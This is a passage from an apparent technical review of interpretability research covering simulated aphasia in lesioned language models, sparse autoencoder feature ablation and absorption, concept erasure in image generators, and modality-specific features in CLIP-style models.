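The researchers used five models with about 1 billion parameters each. They damaged one of seven weight matrices in one layer at a time, setting 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its weights to zero at random. Four matrices belong to attention, which brings in information from earlier words. The query and key matrices determine which words matter, and the value and output matrices determine what information is passed on. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately.

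Each damaged model answered 20 prompts that asked it to write connected text, repeat phrases or show that it understood words and sentences. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked 21 possible symptoms as present or absent. Damage to attention produced at least one symptom in 56.8 per cent of answers, and damage to feed-forward layers did so in 59.4 per cent.

Feed-forward and attention damage differed more in the kinds of symptom they caused than in the totals. Feed-forward damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and answers that drifted off topic, while attention damage led more often to false starts and distorted words. These differences were reliable but small. Unclear meaning, for example, was only 2.2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage than on average across all damage. Problems with meaning and grammar came mostly from damage to early layers,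 and damage to roughly the last 30 per cent of layers had almost no effect.

The researchers scored 6,000 human responses from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, in the same way. Five-sixths came from people with aphasia and the rest from people without it:

| Symptom | Human responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
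| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set scored by human experts, 50 of 306 human samples matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did. Part of the mismatch may arise because the models always produced the most probable next word, which encourages repetitive loops. The difference between attention and feed-forward damage remained when the researchers suppressed repetition, but the way symptoms combined depended on how words were selected.

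*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that damaged models match human syndromes poorly. The researchers removed attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from 11 models and had the models tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on transcripts from people with and without aphasia, and on text that only a malfunctioning machine would produce.

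To imitate Broca's aphasia, for instance, they removed each head on its own and ranked the heads by how Broca-like the classifier judged the resulting answer. They then removed heads together in that order until the classifier gave Broca's aphasia a probability above 50 per cent. Finally, they restored any heads they could without losing the effect. The method produced a Broca-like answer in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and a Wernicke-like answer in 17 of 22. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the damaged models' answers.

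However, the syndromes did not carry over to new prompts, on which only 1 of the damaged models' 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The models had still lost a good deal of language ability. They answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions correctly, down from 8.5. The heads for Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers also overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, about half the heads in the smaller set were typically also in the other set.

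The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. *Artificial Aphasias* damaged matrices according to a fixed plan and recorded the resulting symptoms. The second study searched for a set of heads that would make one answer look aphasic. A model has so many sets of heads that a long search may find one that works for a single answer, even if those heads have no general role in grammar or meaning. The second study also penalised repetition and did not count machine-like failures as successes, whereas the first counted repetition loops as symptoms. Neither study found a part of a model whose removal reliably produces a human syndrome.

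The second study also calculated a direction from the difference between patients' transcripts and those of healthy people, and added it to intact models. With the direction added, 67 of 153 answers to new prompts showed the intended type of aphasic speech. The models can evidently imitate aphasic speech, but this does not show that the direction corresponds to an ability patients have lost.

### Naming pictures

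LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, has matched patients more closely. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to its weights, had it name 175 pictures, and compared its errors with those of 88 people with aphasia after a stroke. They sorted the answers into eight types. For six of these, including correct answers and semantic errors such as "dog" for a cat, the same pictures tended to produce that type of answer in both the model and the patients, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50.

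The other two types were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it. Their correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, neither statistically significant. Yang and colleagues had predicted this difference because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. Correlating errors item by item is a better test than matching overall error rates, because it shows whether people and the model find the same items difficult. But an unfamiliar object or an unclear drawing could be hard for both people and models, so shared difficulty does not establish that they organise meaning in the same way.

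The type of error can also depend on the amount of damage. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that as noise increased, the models first made semantic errors, then invented words, and finally failed to name anything. A semantic error may therefore reflect moderate damage rather than damage to a store of meanings.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used patients' errors to predict which brain areas were damaged, then applied the same formula to LLaVA's errors. In 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions, the damage predicted from LLaVA's errors resembled the damage in the five patients with the most similar errors more closely than expected by chance. But if errors predict the location of damage in people, patients whose errors resemble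 LLaVA's should often have damage near the predicted location, whatever caused LLaVA's errors. The match is therefore weak evidence about how LLaVA is organised, and Fridriksson and colleagues say it does not imply that the model and the brain share a mechanism.

### Living and nonliving things

None of these experiments tested whether a language model can lose knowledge of living things while keeping knowledge of nonliving ones. Liu and colleagues came closer when they looked for neurons that represent kinds of subject, including people, companies, landmarks, stars and superheroes. They used sentence beginnings such as "Lincoln has a", because "has a" can follow many kinds of subject and so doesn't indicate which kind it is. Most of the neurons they found were linked to either a relation or a kind of subject, but some were linked to both, such as those shared by companies and the relation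 between a company and its chief executive.

Removing 3,000 neurons for superheroes, stars or Pokémon caused very large losses on questions about those subjects. In the larger model, removing neurons for people had little effect, and removing those for presidents improved the answers about presidents, all of which were dates. Liu and colleagues compared these results with the effects of removing random neurons, but not with losses on other kinds of subject, so a large loss on stars does not show that the model could still answer questions about superheroes.

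*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examines a related distinction, between people and inanimate things or events. The researchers gave four models pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where a person is likely to come next, and "The bridge was flooded by the", where a storm is more likely. For each sentence, they compared the average score of over 400 nouns for people with the average score of over 400 nouns for inanimate things and events. The right kind of noun had the higher average in both sentences for 45 to 50 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

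Punzo and colleagues used only sentence pairs the models got right, and looked for a small set of connections that could restore most of the difference between the two sentences. They copied the values on those connections from the first sentence into the processing of the second. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74 per cent of its connections to restore 85 per cent of the difference, while the other models needed 7 to 13 per cent. Random sets of connections had no such effect. The most important components were mainly feed-forward blocks spread over many layers, and the connections worked only partly on other tests of animacy.

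The experiment left out animals and plants because Punzo and colleagues were interested in who or what could perform an action. Their measure also cannot identify a loss limited to one category. Suppose nouns for people score 5 and nouns for inanimate things score 3, a difference of 2. An ablation could remove this difference by lowering the score for people to 3 or by raising the score for inanimate things to 5. Only the first would resemble a selective loss, and even then the model might retain all other information about people.

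Searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no study that removes neurons from a language model and compares its remaining knowledge of living and nonliving things. Journals in psychology and neuroscience may contain one. Liu and colleagues' methods suggest how to run such a test, since kinds of subject correspond roughly to categories, and some relations, such as an object's colour, correspond to knowledge types. If a model had separate neurons for animals and for colour, removing each set should have these effects:

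| Question | Without the animal neurons | Without the colour neurons |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is a flamingo? | Fails | Fails |
| What does a flamingo eat? | Fails | Correct |
| What colour is a fire engine? | Correct | Fails |
| What is a fire engine for? | Correct | Correct |

The questions about animals and nonliving things would have to be equally difficult for the intact model, as in any test of selectivity, and the nonliving things would have to resemble one another as closely as the animals do. The facts would also have to be about equally common in the model's training text, because Liu and colleagues found that rarer facts tended to be more fragile.

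## Removing sparse autoencoder features to erase one concept

A neuron often helps to represent several concepts, so removing it to erase one of them can damage the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers smaller parts to remove, called features, and they hope that each feature tracks a single property. If so, reducing the activity of the features for dogs should make a network fail on dogs and little else. But finding all the features for one concept can be hard, and some may be just as active for other concepts.

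### The procedure

Suppose a is the list of unit values in one layer. Erasing a concept from it takes five steps.

1. Encode the activation. The SAE calculates the strength of every feature as f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc). Each row of W_enc takes a reading for one feature, b_enc raises or lowers that reading, and σ sets low readings to zero.

2. Find the features for the concept, usually by comparing inputs that contain it with inputs that don't.

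3. Lower those features, often to zero. This changes f to f′.

4. Decode. Multiply each feature's direction by its new strength and add up the results. In symbols, this is W_dec f′ + b_dec, where the columns of W_dec are the directions.

5. Keep or discard the reconstruction error. Even with no features lowered, the decoded activation differs slightly from a. To discard this difference, pass on the decoded activation as it is. To keep it, subtract only what the lowered features contributed, which gives a − W_dec(f − f′).

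In the two-unit network, fur has the direction (1, 1) and shine has the direction (1, −1). Suppose the activation is (3, 1.2), and an SAE gives fur a strength of 2 and shine a strength of 1. Its reconstruction is (3, 1), so the error is (0, 0.2). Removing fur gives (1, −1) if we discard the error and (1, −0.8) if we keep it.

Discarding the SAE's reconstruction error changes the activation even when no feature has been lowered, so for a fair comparison, the baseline should be a model that runs on the SAE's unedited reconstruction. Keeping the error avoids this problem, but any trace of the concept in the error remains after the removal.

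The second step has the same pitfall as choosing neurons by their activity, because some features are active for almost everything. For an image generator, Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses a contrast score, which is a feature's share of all the activation in pictures of the concept minus its share in pictures of other things. A feature with 8 per cent of the activation in pictures of dogs and 1 per cent elsewhere would score 0.07. Baker counts activation only in the part of each picture that shows the object, so a grass feature doesn't score highly just because most of the dogs are standing on grass.

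An SAE can also avoid some of the unintended damage that projection causes. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, projecting out the animal direction also weakened the hammer's tool reading. Suppose an SAE sets any animal reading below 0.7 to zero. The hammer's animal reading is 0.6, so the animal feature is inactive and removing it doesn't affect the hammer. This works only if the feature is active for the right inputs.

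### Why removing one feature may not be enough

In larger dictionaries, several narrow features may replace one broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an example in Gemma-2-2B, where one SAE feature was active for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A classifier that used both features identified words starting with that letter much better than a classifier that used only one. Removing either feature alone would therefore leave part of the concept in place.

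Shi and colleagues point out that a split may only help the SAE do better on its training objective, so it does not prove that the model itself makes the finer distinction.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE for the same model, one feature was active for most words starting with S but not for "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. That component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the "starts with S" direction.

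Chanin and colleagues zeroed features one at a time while the model processed "short", keeping the reconstruction error throughout, and measured how far the score for the letter S fell relative to the other letters. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they projected the "starts with S" direction out of that feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model's score for S had therefore depended on first-letter information in a feature that seemed to represent a single word.

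This happens because training pushes the SAE to use few features. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s represents starting with S, w represents the word itself, and the two directions have length one and are at right angles. Using a separate feature for each direction requires a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along s + w can represent the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training that penalises total strength therefore favours the single feature, as long as "short" always starts with S.

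Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a second, the SAE feature for the first absorbed the second's direction. Dog and animal are related in this way, because every dog is an animal.

Suppose an SAE has an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature. As before, a stands for what animals share, and d and c for what is distinctive about dogs and cats. This is what remains of each activation after a removal:

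| Feature removed | Dog, without absorption | Dog, with absorption | Cat, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | d | a + d | c |
| "Dog" | a | Nothing | a + c |

If the "dog" feature has absorbed the animal information for dogs, removing the "animal" feature affects cats but not dogs. This exception comes from the SAE, and the network represents both animals in the same way, but an experimenter might conclude that it represents dogs separately from other animals. Removing the "dog" feature also erases the information that a dog is an animal, which the experimenter didn't intend.

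These experiments did not test animal concepts. As Shi and colleagues note, the ablation of "short" supports absorption for only one feature in one dictionary. SAEs trained separately on the same layer may also learn different features. But Chanin and colleagues developed a general measure of absorption and found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active features did not eliminate it.

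### Removing groups of features together

If several features carry one concept, researchers can remove them as a group. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found such groups in Gemma 2 2B from only a few prompts. For each prompt, they took the five most active SAE features at every word in every layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text and treated each remaining set of linked features as a group.

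They asked the model for the capital, currency and language of ten countries. Some groups appeared whenever a prompt mentioned a particular country, and others whenever it asked for a particular kind of fact. The most probable next words changed in different ways when Deng and colleagues set each kind of group to zero:

| Question | Intact | Without the country's group | Without the group for capitals |
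|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 10% | "the" 12%, China 7%, Beijing 6% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Abuja 85% | "New" 8%, Islamabad 7%, Kathmandu 6% | Lagos 17%, "the" 12%, Nigeria 7% |

After the country's group of features was removed, the model still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Removing the group for capitals instead left it producing words connected with the right country. Ablating a language group had a similar effect on translation. For example, after the ablation, the model gave "Love" a probability of 42 per cent when asked for the Spanish for "love".

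Deng and colleagues chose the groups for countries and facts partly because removing them changed the answers in this way, so the double dissociation between the two parts of a question is partly a result of that selection. In a better test, which used questions with new wording, they set one country's group to zero and strengthened another's, so that a question about China should get the answer for Nigeria. This worked 96 per cent of the time with whole groups and 83 per cent with only the most influential feature for each country, which suggests that one feature carried much of the concept but not all of it.

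They also checked for collateral damage, using tasks on which the intact model was always right. The verb task asked for changes such as a synonym or the past tense:

| Groups removed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

For tests within the same task, Deng and colleagues left out questions that shared both the concept and the relation of the removed feature groups. Removing the groups for country facts or translation did little damage elsewhere. Removing the verb groups damaged translation almost as much as other verb questions, so those groups were not specific to verbs. Deng and colleagues also discarded the reconstruction error, but this cannot have done much harm by itself, since accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent.

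The country groups may represent the country's name as much as facts about the country. Eight of the ten begin in the first layer, where the model has done little processing beyond identifying each word. If an ablation removes the information about which country the question names, the answer will be wrong even if the facts about China are intact. Deng and colleagues also wanted to study animal classification, but Gemma 2 2B could not do that task accurately enough.

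### Full and graded removal

The more features we remove from a group, the more likely it is that some of them also matter for other concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured this overlap in Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they took the 80 units or SAE features with the highest average activity, then divided the number that appeared in every concept's set by the number that appeared in at least one set. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent among the model's own units, 18 per cent in an SAE with 16,000 features, and lower still in an SAE with 65,000.

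But a feature can be active for two concepts and still tell them apart if it takes different values for each. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of values. For two concepts, their separability score is:

separability = √(H(both) − ½(H(first) + H(second)))

H measures, in bits, how unpredictable a feature's value is for inputs from one concept or from an equal mixture of both. Suppose a feature is high for 90 per cent of nouns and 10 per cent of verbs, and low otherwise. In an equal mixture it is high half the time, so H is 1. For nouns or verbs alone, H is 0.47. The score is √(1 − 0.47), or 0.73. A score of 0 would mean that the feature had the same distribution for both.

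For parts of speech, the average score rose from 0.34 in the model's own units to 0.60 in the larger SAE. Part of this rise may come from features active for only one concept, which Fereidouni and colleagues automatically scored as 1.

They used these differences to lower features by degrees. Their method estimates the probability that a feature's current value came from the target concept, and lowers the value by that proportion. For example, suppose the target concept is nouns and the only other concept is verbs. If a value of 4 is three times as likely for a noun as for a verb, the probability of a noun is 75 per cent, so the method lowers the value by 75 per cent, to 1. If a value of 2 is three times as likely for a verb as for a noun, the method lowers it by only 25 per cent, to 1.5. The method does not change values far outside the target concept's usual range.

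Full removal instead sets the most active features for the concept to zero. Fereidouni and colleagues compared the two methods on parts of speech and on DBpedia, a set of short descriptions in 14 classes that include animals, plants, companies and buildings. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, with the larger SAE:

| Test | What they changed | Method | Loss on the target | Average loss on other concepts |
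|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | The model's own units | Full | 71.0 | 59.4 |
| Parts of speech | The model's own units | Graded | 27.6 | 5.1 |
| Parts of speech | SAE features | Full | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Parts of speech | SAE features | Graded | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| DBpedia | The model's own units | Full | 36.4 | 19.4 |
| DBpedia | The model's own units | Graded | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| DBpedia | SAE features | Full | 41.3 | 13.8 |
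| DBpedia | SAE features | Graded | 41.1 | 1.2 |

Selectivity depended on how the SAE features were removed. For parts of speech, full removal damaged every concept equally. Graded removal was much more selective, and on DBpedia it erased the target almost as thoroughly as full removal with hardly any damage to other concepts. But graded removal has an advantage because it uses the other concepts' values to decide what to spare, so it might do more damage to concepts outside the test.

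Accuracy can also understate the damage to other concepts. On a set of news articles sorted by topic, full removal of SAE features lowered the model's confidence in the right answer by 43.4 points on the target topic and 42.8 on the others. Accuracy fell by 67.4 points on the target but only 7.1 on the others, because on those topics the model usually still gave the right answer more confidence than any wrong one. With graded removal, confidence fell by 41.2 points on the target and rose by 3.1 on the others.

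Fereidouni and colleagues made all these changes at the end of the model's last layer, at the word where it gives its answer. A feature there may contribute more to producing the word "animal" than to recognising an animal from its description. The DBpedia results are also averages over 14 classes, so we can't tell whether erasing the animal concept harmed classification of plants more than of buildings.

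### Which objects suffer in an image generator

Experiments with image generators show more clearly which other concepts an erasure damages. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text prompt. Most methods for erasing a concept from such a model change its weights, usually by further training, and do not use an SAE.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) retrained the Stable Diffusion generator in this way. They tested it on 25 objects in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They generated 500 pictures for each object and counted a picture as a success if the object was among an image classifier's five most probable answers.

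When they retrained the model to treat "English Springer" like an empty prompt, it stopped producing recognisable English Springers. These were the effects on other objects:

| Object | Success before | Effect of erasing English Springer |
|---|---|---|
| Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel, Border collie | Mostly near 100% | Clear drop |
| Bell cote, oboe | About 60% | Clear drop |
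| Most other vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment | Mostly near 100% | Little or none |

Whatever Bui and colleagues erased, including a painter's style, the model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold a church's bells. These objects were fragile because the model drew them poorly to begin with, so the damage from erasing spaniels doesn't show that the model uses the same features for spaniels and oboes. In a later version of Stable Diffusion, the two fragile objects were bell cotes and projectors. Images of the other dogs, by contrast, got worse mainly when the erased object was a dog.

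Erasing one object could harm a related object more than erasing the second harmed the first. The damage also depended on what the model learned to draw instead. It was smallest when Bui and colleagues retrained the model to draw a close relative of the erased object, such as a Clumber spaniel in place of an English Springer, and larger when they used an empty prompt or an unrelated object. The choice of substitute therefore affects the result, much as the replacement value does in an ablation, so the amount of damage is not a pure measure of how many features two objects share.

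The damage may be less local than these 25 objects suggest. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion, using 79 everyday objects and prompts such as "small red metallic chair". The unedited model produced about 92 per cent of the objects it should have kept. After an erasure, this fell to between 53 and 68 per cent, depending on the method and on which model checked the pictures. Objects closer in meaning to the erased one were affected more, as in the English Springer experiment, but the average loss was far larger than in that experiment.

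Saha and colleagues also found errors in how the edited models combined objects with their properties. After they erased couches, for example, a prompt that mentioned a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. A test that checked only whether the image contained a plant would miss this error.

Different tests may explain some of the disagreement about how far damage spreads. Bui and colleagues used simple names and accepted any of the classifier's top five answers, so an object could become much less recognisable and still pass. In both studies, related objects were damaged most, but neither study shows why. English Springers and English setters, for example, belong to the same category, look alike and share a word in their names. Retraining could have changed how the model responds to the name, how it draws the dog, or both.

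### SAE removal compared with retraining

Baker (2026) removed SAE features from the generator SDXL-Turbo without changing its weights, and kept the reconstruction error. The test covered 20 objects, each in 50 artistic styles. For each removed object, that left 950 pictures of other things in which to look for collateral damage. Baker compared the new method, ESSI, with SAeUron, an earlier SAE method by Cywiński and Deja:

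| Method | How Baker set the strength | Target pictures that lost the object | Other objects still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | By trying several values | 93.7% | 98.3% |
| ESSI | By trying several values | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| SAeUron | Automatically | 72.2% | 97.8% |
| ESSI | Automatically | 67.6% | 99.0% |

CASL, an SAE method that trains its features to match chosen concepts, did less well. When Baker tried several strengths at the same layer, it removed the object from only 19.1 per cent of target pictures and kept 81.2 per cent of the others. CASL was originally tested on a different generator and on facial features.

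The averages for SAeUron and ESSI look much better than those for the retraining methods, but they could be consistent with serious damage to one related object. With SAeUron, about 16 of the 950 pictures of other objects (1.7 per cent) were no longer recognisable as the intended object. If all 16 were meant to show the object most like the erased one, the generator would have failed on about a third of that object's 50 pictures. The same calculation for ESSI gives about 5 pictures, or a tenth. Checking whether this happened would require separate results for each object.

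These methods also do more than remove features. They multiply a feature's strength by its average strength on the concept and by a number, usually negative. For example, if the strength is 2, the average is 0.5 and the number is −10, the new strength is −10 × 0.5 × 2 = −10. All the values Baker tried by hand were negative, so those edits reversed the features instead of setting them to zero. The objects may have disappeared because the reversed features produced an abnormal signal against them. The results show that reversing these features can suppress an object, but not that the generator needs them to draw it.

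Two other methods use SAE features to guide retraining. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds features that are strong and consistently active for prompts with the concept but not for matched prompts without it. It then retrains the generator to weaken those features while keeping the others close to their original strengths. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lowers the chosen features in one block of the generator, decodes the result and trains that block to produce the edited output by itself. After retraining, neither method needs the SAE to generate pictures.

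| Work | What it changes | Are the weights changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Groups of SAE features in a language model | No |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | SAE features or units in a language model | No |
| Baker, including the test of SAeUron | SAE features in an image generator | No |
| Bui and colleagues | An image generator, without an SAE | Yes |
| Saha and colleagues | An image generator, by six methods without an SAE | Yes |
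| Jiang and colleagues | An image generator, guided by SAE features | Yes |
| Xiahou and colleagues | One block of an image generator, guided by SAE features | Yes |

If the model draws a related object worse after SAE removal, that object probably depended on one of the lowered features, because the edit leaves everything else in that layer unchanged. After retraining, the same loss could come from any of the weights that changed. Jiang and colleagues try to limit such losses by holding the other features steady, and they report that the overall distribution of pictures generated from general captions stayed close to the original model's. That measure compares whole collections of pictures, so it could miss damage to a single breed of dog.

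## Whether images and text use the same features for a concept

When researchers train an SAE on a model that takes both images and text, they often find a modality split, in which one feature is active for photographs of a concept, such as baseball, and another is active for captions that mention it. The model may represent baseball in two ways, or the SAE may have divided a single representation in two, much as absorption can leave dogs out of an SAE's animal feature.

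### One space for pictures and captions

Most of this research uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or models like it. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings from both encoders have the same length, so a picture and a caption become two points in one space. *Generative Models* (2026) describes how CLIP learns from batches of N pictures and their N captions. The model calculates the similarity between every picture and every caption, and training raises the N similarities for true pairs and lowers all the others. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest.

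We might expect this training to put a picture and its caption in nearly the same place. Instead, pictures cluster in one region of the space and captions in another, which researchers call the modality gap. Here is a simplified example with three directions at right angles:

| Input | Modality | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The word "dog" | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
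| Picture of a cat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The word "cat" | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

The dot product of the dog picture with the word "dog" is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, while its dot product with the cat picture is 0.36. The dog picture is therefore closer to the cat picture than to the word "dog". The model still labels the dog picture correctly because its dot product with the word "cat" is only −0.36.

*Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

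gap = ‖average of images − average of texts‖

In the example, the averages are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4), so the gap is 1.2. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) summarises several proposed causes of the gap. The two encoders start training from different random weights, training may then preserve the separation, and a picture usually contains information that its caption leaves out.

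A large gap does not necessarily make a model worse. *Bigger Text Encoders* found that the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, while accuracy on new classification tasks followed a different pattern. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) cites several studies in which closing the gap did not always improve performance. A gap also does not prove that images and text use different features for dogs. In the table, they share the same dog direction and differ only along the modality direction.

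### Features active for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for shared features in four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each feature they calculated a modality score:

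modality score = average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on texts)

A feature with an average strength of 0.9 on images and 0.1 on texts scores 0.9. A feature active only on images scores 1, one active only on texts scores 0, and one with equal average strength on both scores 0.5.

In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but they were mostly weak or rarely active. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its average strength, almost all activity came from features that only one modality used.

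This is puzzling, because the models match pictures with captions well. If a picture and its caption have no active features in common, their similarity must come from different features that point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured this with a bridge score. For feature i in the picture and feature j in the caption, it is:

bridge score = average of (strength of i × strength of j) over matched pairs × cosine between their directions

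Suppose a picture feature for surfboards and a caption feature for surfing have an average product of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.6. Their bridge score is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A caption feature for sunny weather might occur with surfboards more often, with an average product of 0.3, but score only 0.03 because its cosine with the surfboard feature is 0.1. In the trained SAEs, one picture feature for surfboards had high scores with a group of related caption features.

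The bridge scores for all pairs of features add up to the average similarity between the SAE's reconstructions of a picture and its caption, apart from any constant terms. Each score therefore shows how much one pair of features contributes to that similarity. However, the scores are calculated only from pictures with their own captions, so two features that are active for nearly every picture and every caption could have a high bridge score without helping the model choose the right caption over a wrong one.

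### Nearly at right angles to modality

A feature that is active only for images might just represent "this is an image". To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier, measuring how accurately the strength of embeddings along that direction separated images from texts. An accuracy of 100 per cent means that the direction marks modality, and 50 per cent means that it is at right angles to every direction that does.

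Many features came close to 50 per cent, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. The SAE used these features for one modality, but their directions carried almost no information about modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to how an SAE selects active features. Their SAEs kept only the highest readings in each batch of inputs and set the rest to zero, so a small difference between modalities could determine whether a feature was active.

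The dog example can show this. Suppose the SAE has a dog feature with the direction (0.1, 0.995, 0), which is 84 degrees from the modality direction, and ignores any reading below 0.8:

| Input | Reading | Strength after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The word "dog" | −0.06 + 0.80 = 0.74 | 0 |

The feature now has a modality score of 1, although it is mostly about dogs. Its direction would also poorly distinguish real pictures from real captions, because differences in subject would change the reading by far more than 0.12. A lower cut-off would make the feature active for both, so repeating the analysis at several cut-offs would help test this explanation.

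### What a second training run finds

Separate training runs can give an SAE different features, so Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and different random starting weights. For each pair of runs, they matched features to maximise the total cosine similarity, then averaged the cosines. Two runs with identical features would score 1.

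Stability averaged only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 across the 512 most used features in each run. Those 512 accounted for about 99 per cent of all activity, so nearly all the instability came from features the SAE rarely used. The most used features also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the training data from five images for every text to five texts for every image.

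The finding that most activity belongs to single-modality features therefore holds, because it depends on the stable features. Counts that treat every feature equally, including the number of features at right angles to modality, are much less reliable. The result about right angles still partly holds, because although many of the strongest features clearly marked modality, features less aligned with it had a considerable share of the activity.

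Conclusions about particular concepts are the least secure. The stable features included ones for "red" and "two women", while a feature for yaks was among the rare ones. Using one of these SAEs to test whether animal concepts are more divided between images and text than tool concepts would require many unstable features.

Stability across the five SAEs is also limited evidence, because all five had the same training objective. If that objective tends to split shared concepts, it would do so in every run.

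### Two directions for one concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split reflects a real difference in the model. They describe the embeddings of a picture and its caption as:

x = Φz and y = Ψz

Here x is the picture's embedding, y is the caption's, and z lists how strongly each concept is present. The columns of Φ (φ₁, φ₂, …) are the concepts' directions in images, and the columns of Ψ (ψ₁, ψ₂, …) are their directions in text. Both embeddings share z, but baseball can have a different direction in images than in text.

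To estimate these directions, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on images and another on texts, using COCO and four models: CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They treated an image feature and a text feature as likely to represent the same concept if their strengths rose and fell together across matched image-text pairs. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two features' directions.

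In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42 (a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees). Two features for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or an angle of 60 degrees. In all four models, pairs with higher correlations tended to have more similar directions, but even pairs with correlations above 0.8 rarely had distances near zero.

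The baseball pair shows why an SAE would use two features. Suppose baseball is the only concept in a picture and its caption, with strength 1 in both, so that x = φ and y = ψ.

1. If the SAE has only one feature for both, its best direction is halfway between φ and ψ. The cosine between this direction and each of the two is √((1 + 0.58)/2), or 0.89. The reconstruction captures 0.79 of each embedding's squared length and loses 0.21.

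2. If the SAE has a feature along φ and another along ψ, the picture gives a reading of 1 on the first and 0.58 on the second. An SAE that keeps only the highest reading reconstructs the picture perfectly. The caption activates the second feature, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly too.

Lee and colleagues prove the general result for SAEs with at least twice as many features as there are concepts. When an input seldom has more than one active concept, the most accurate solution gives each concept's image and text directions separate features. With fewer features, the SAE has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those at small angles to each other. These may belong to the same concept in two modalities or to two different concepts.

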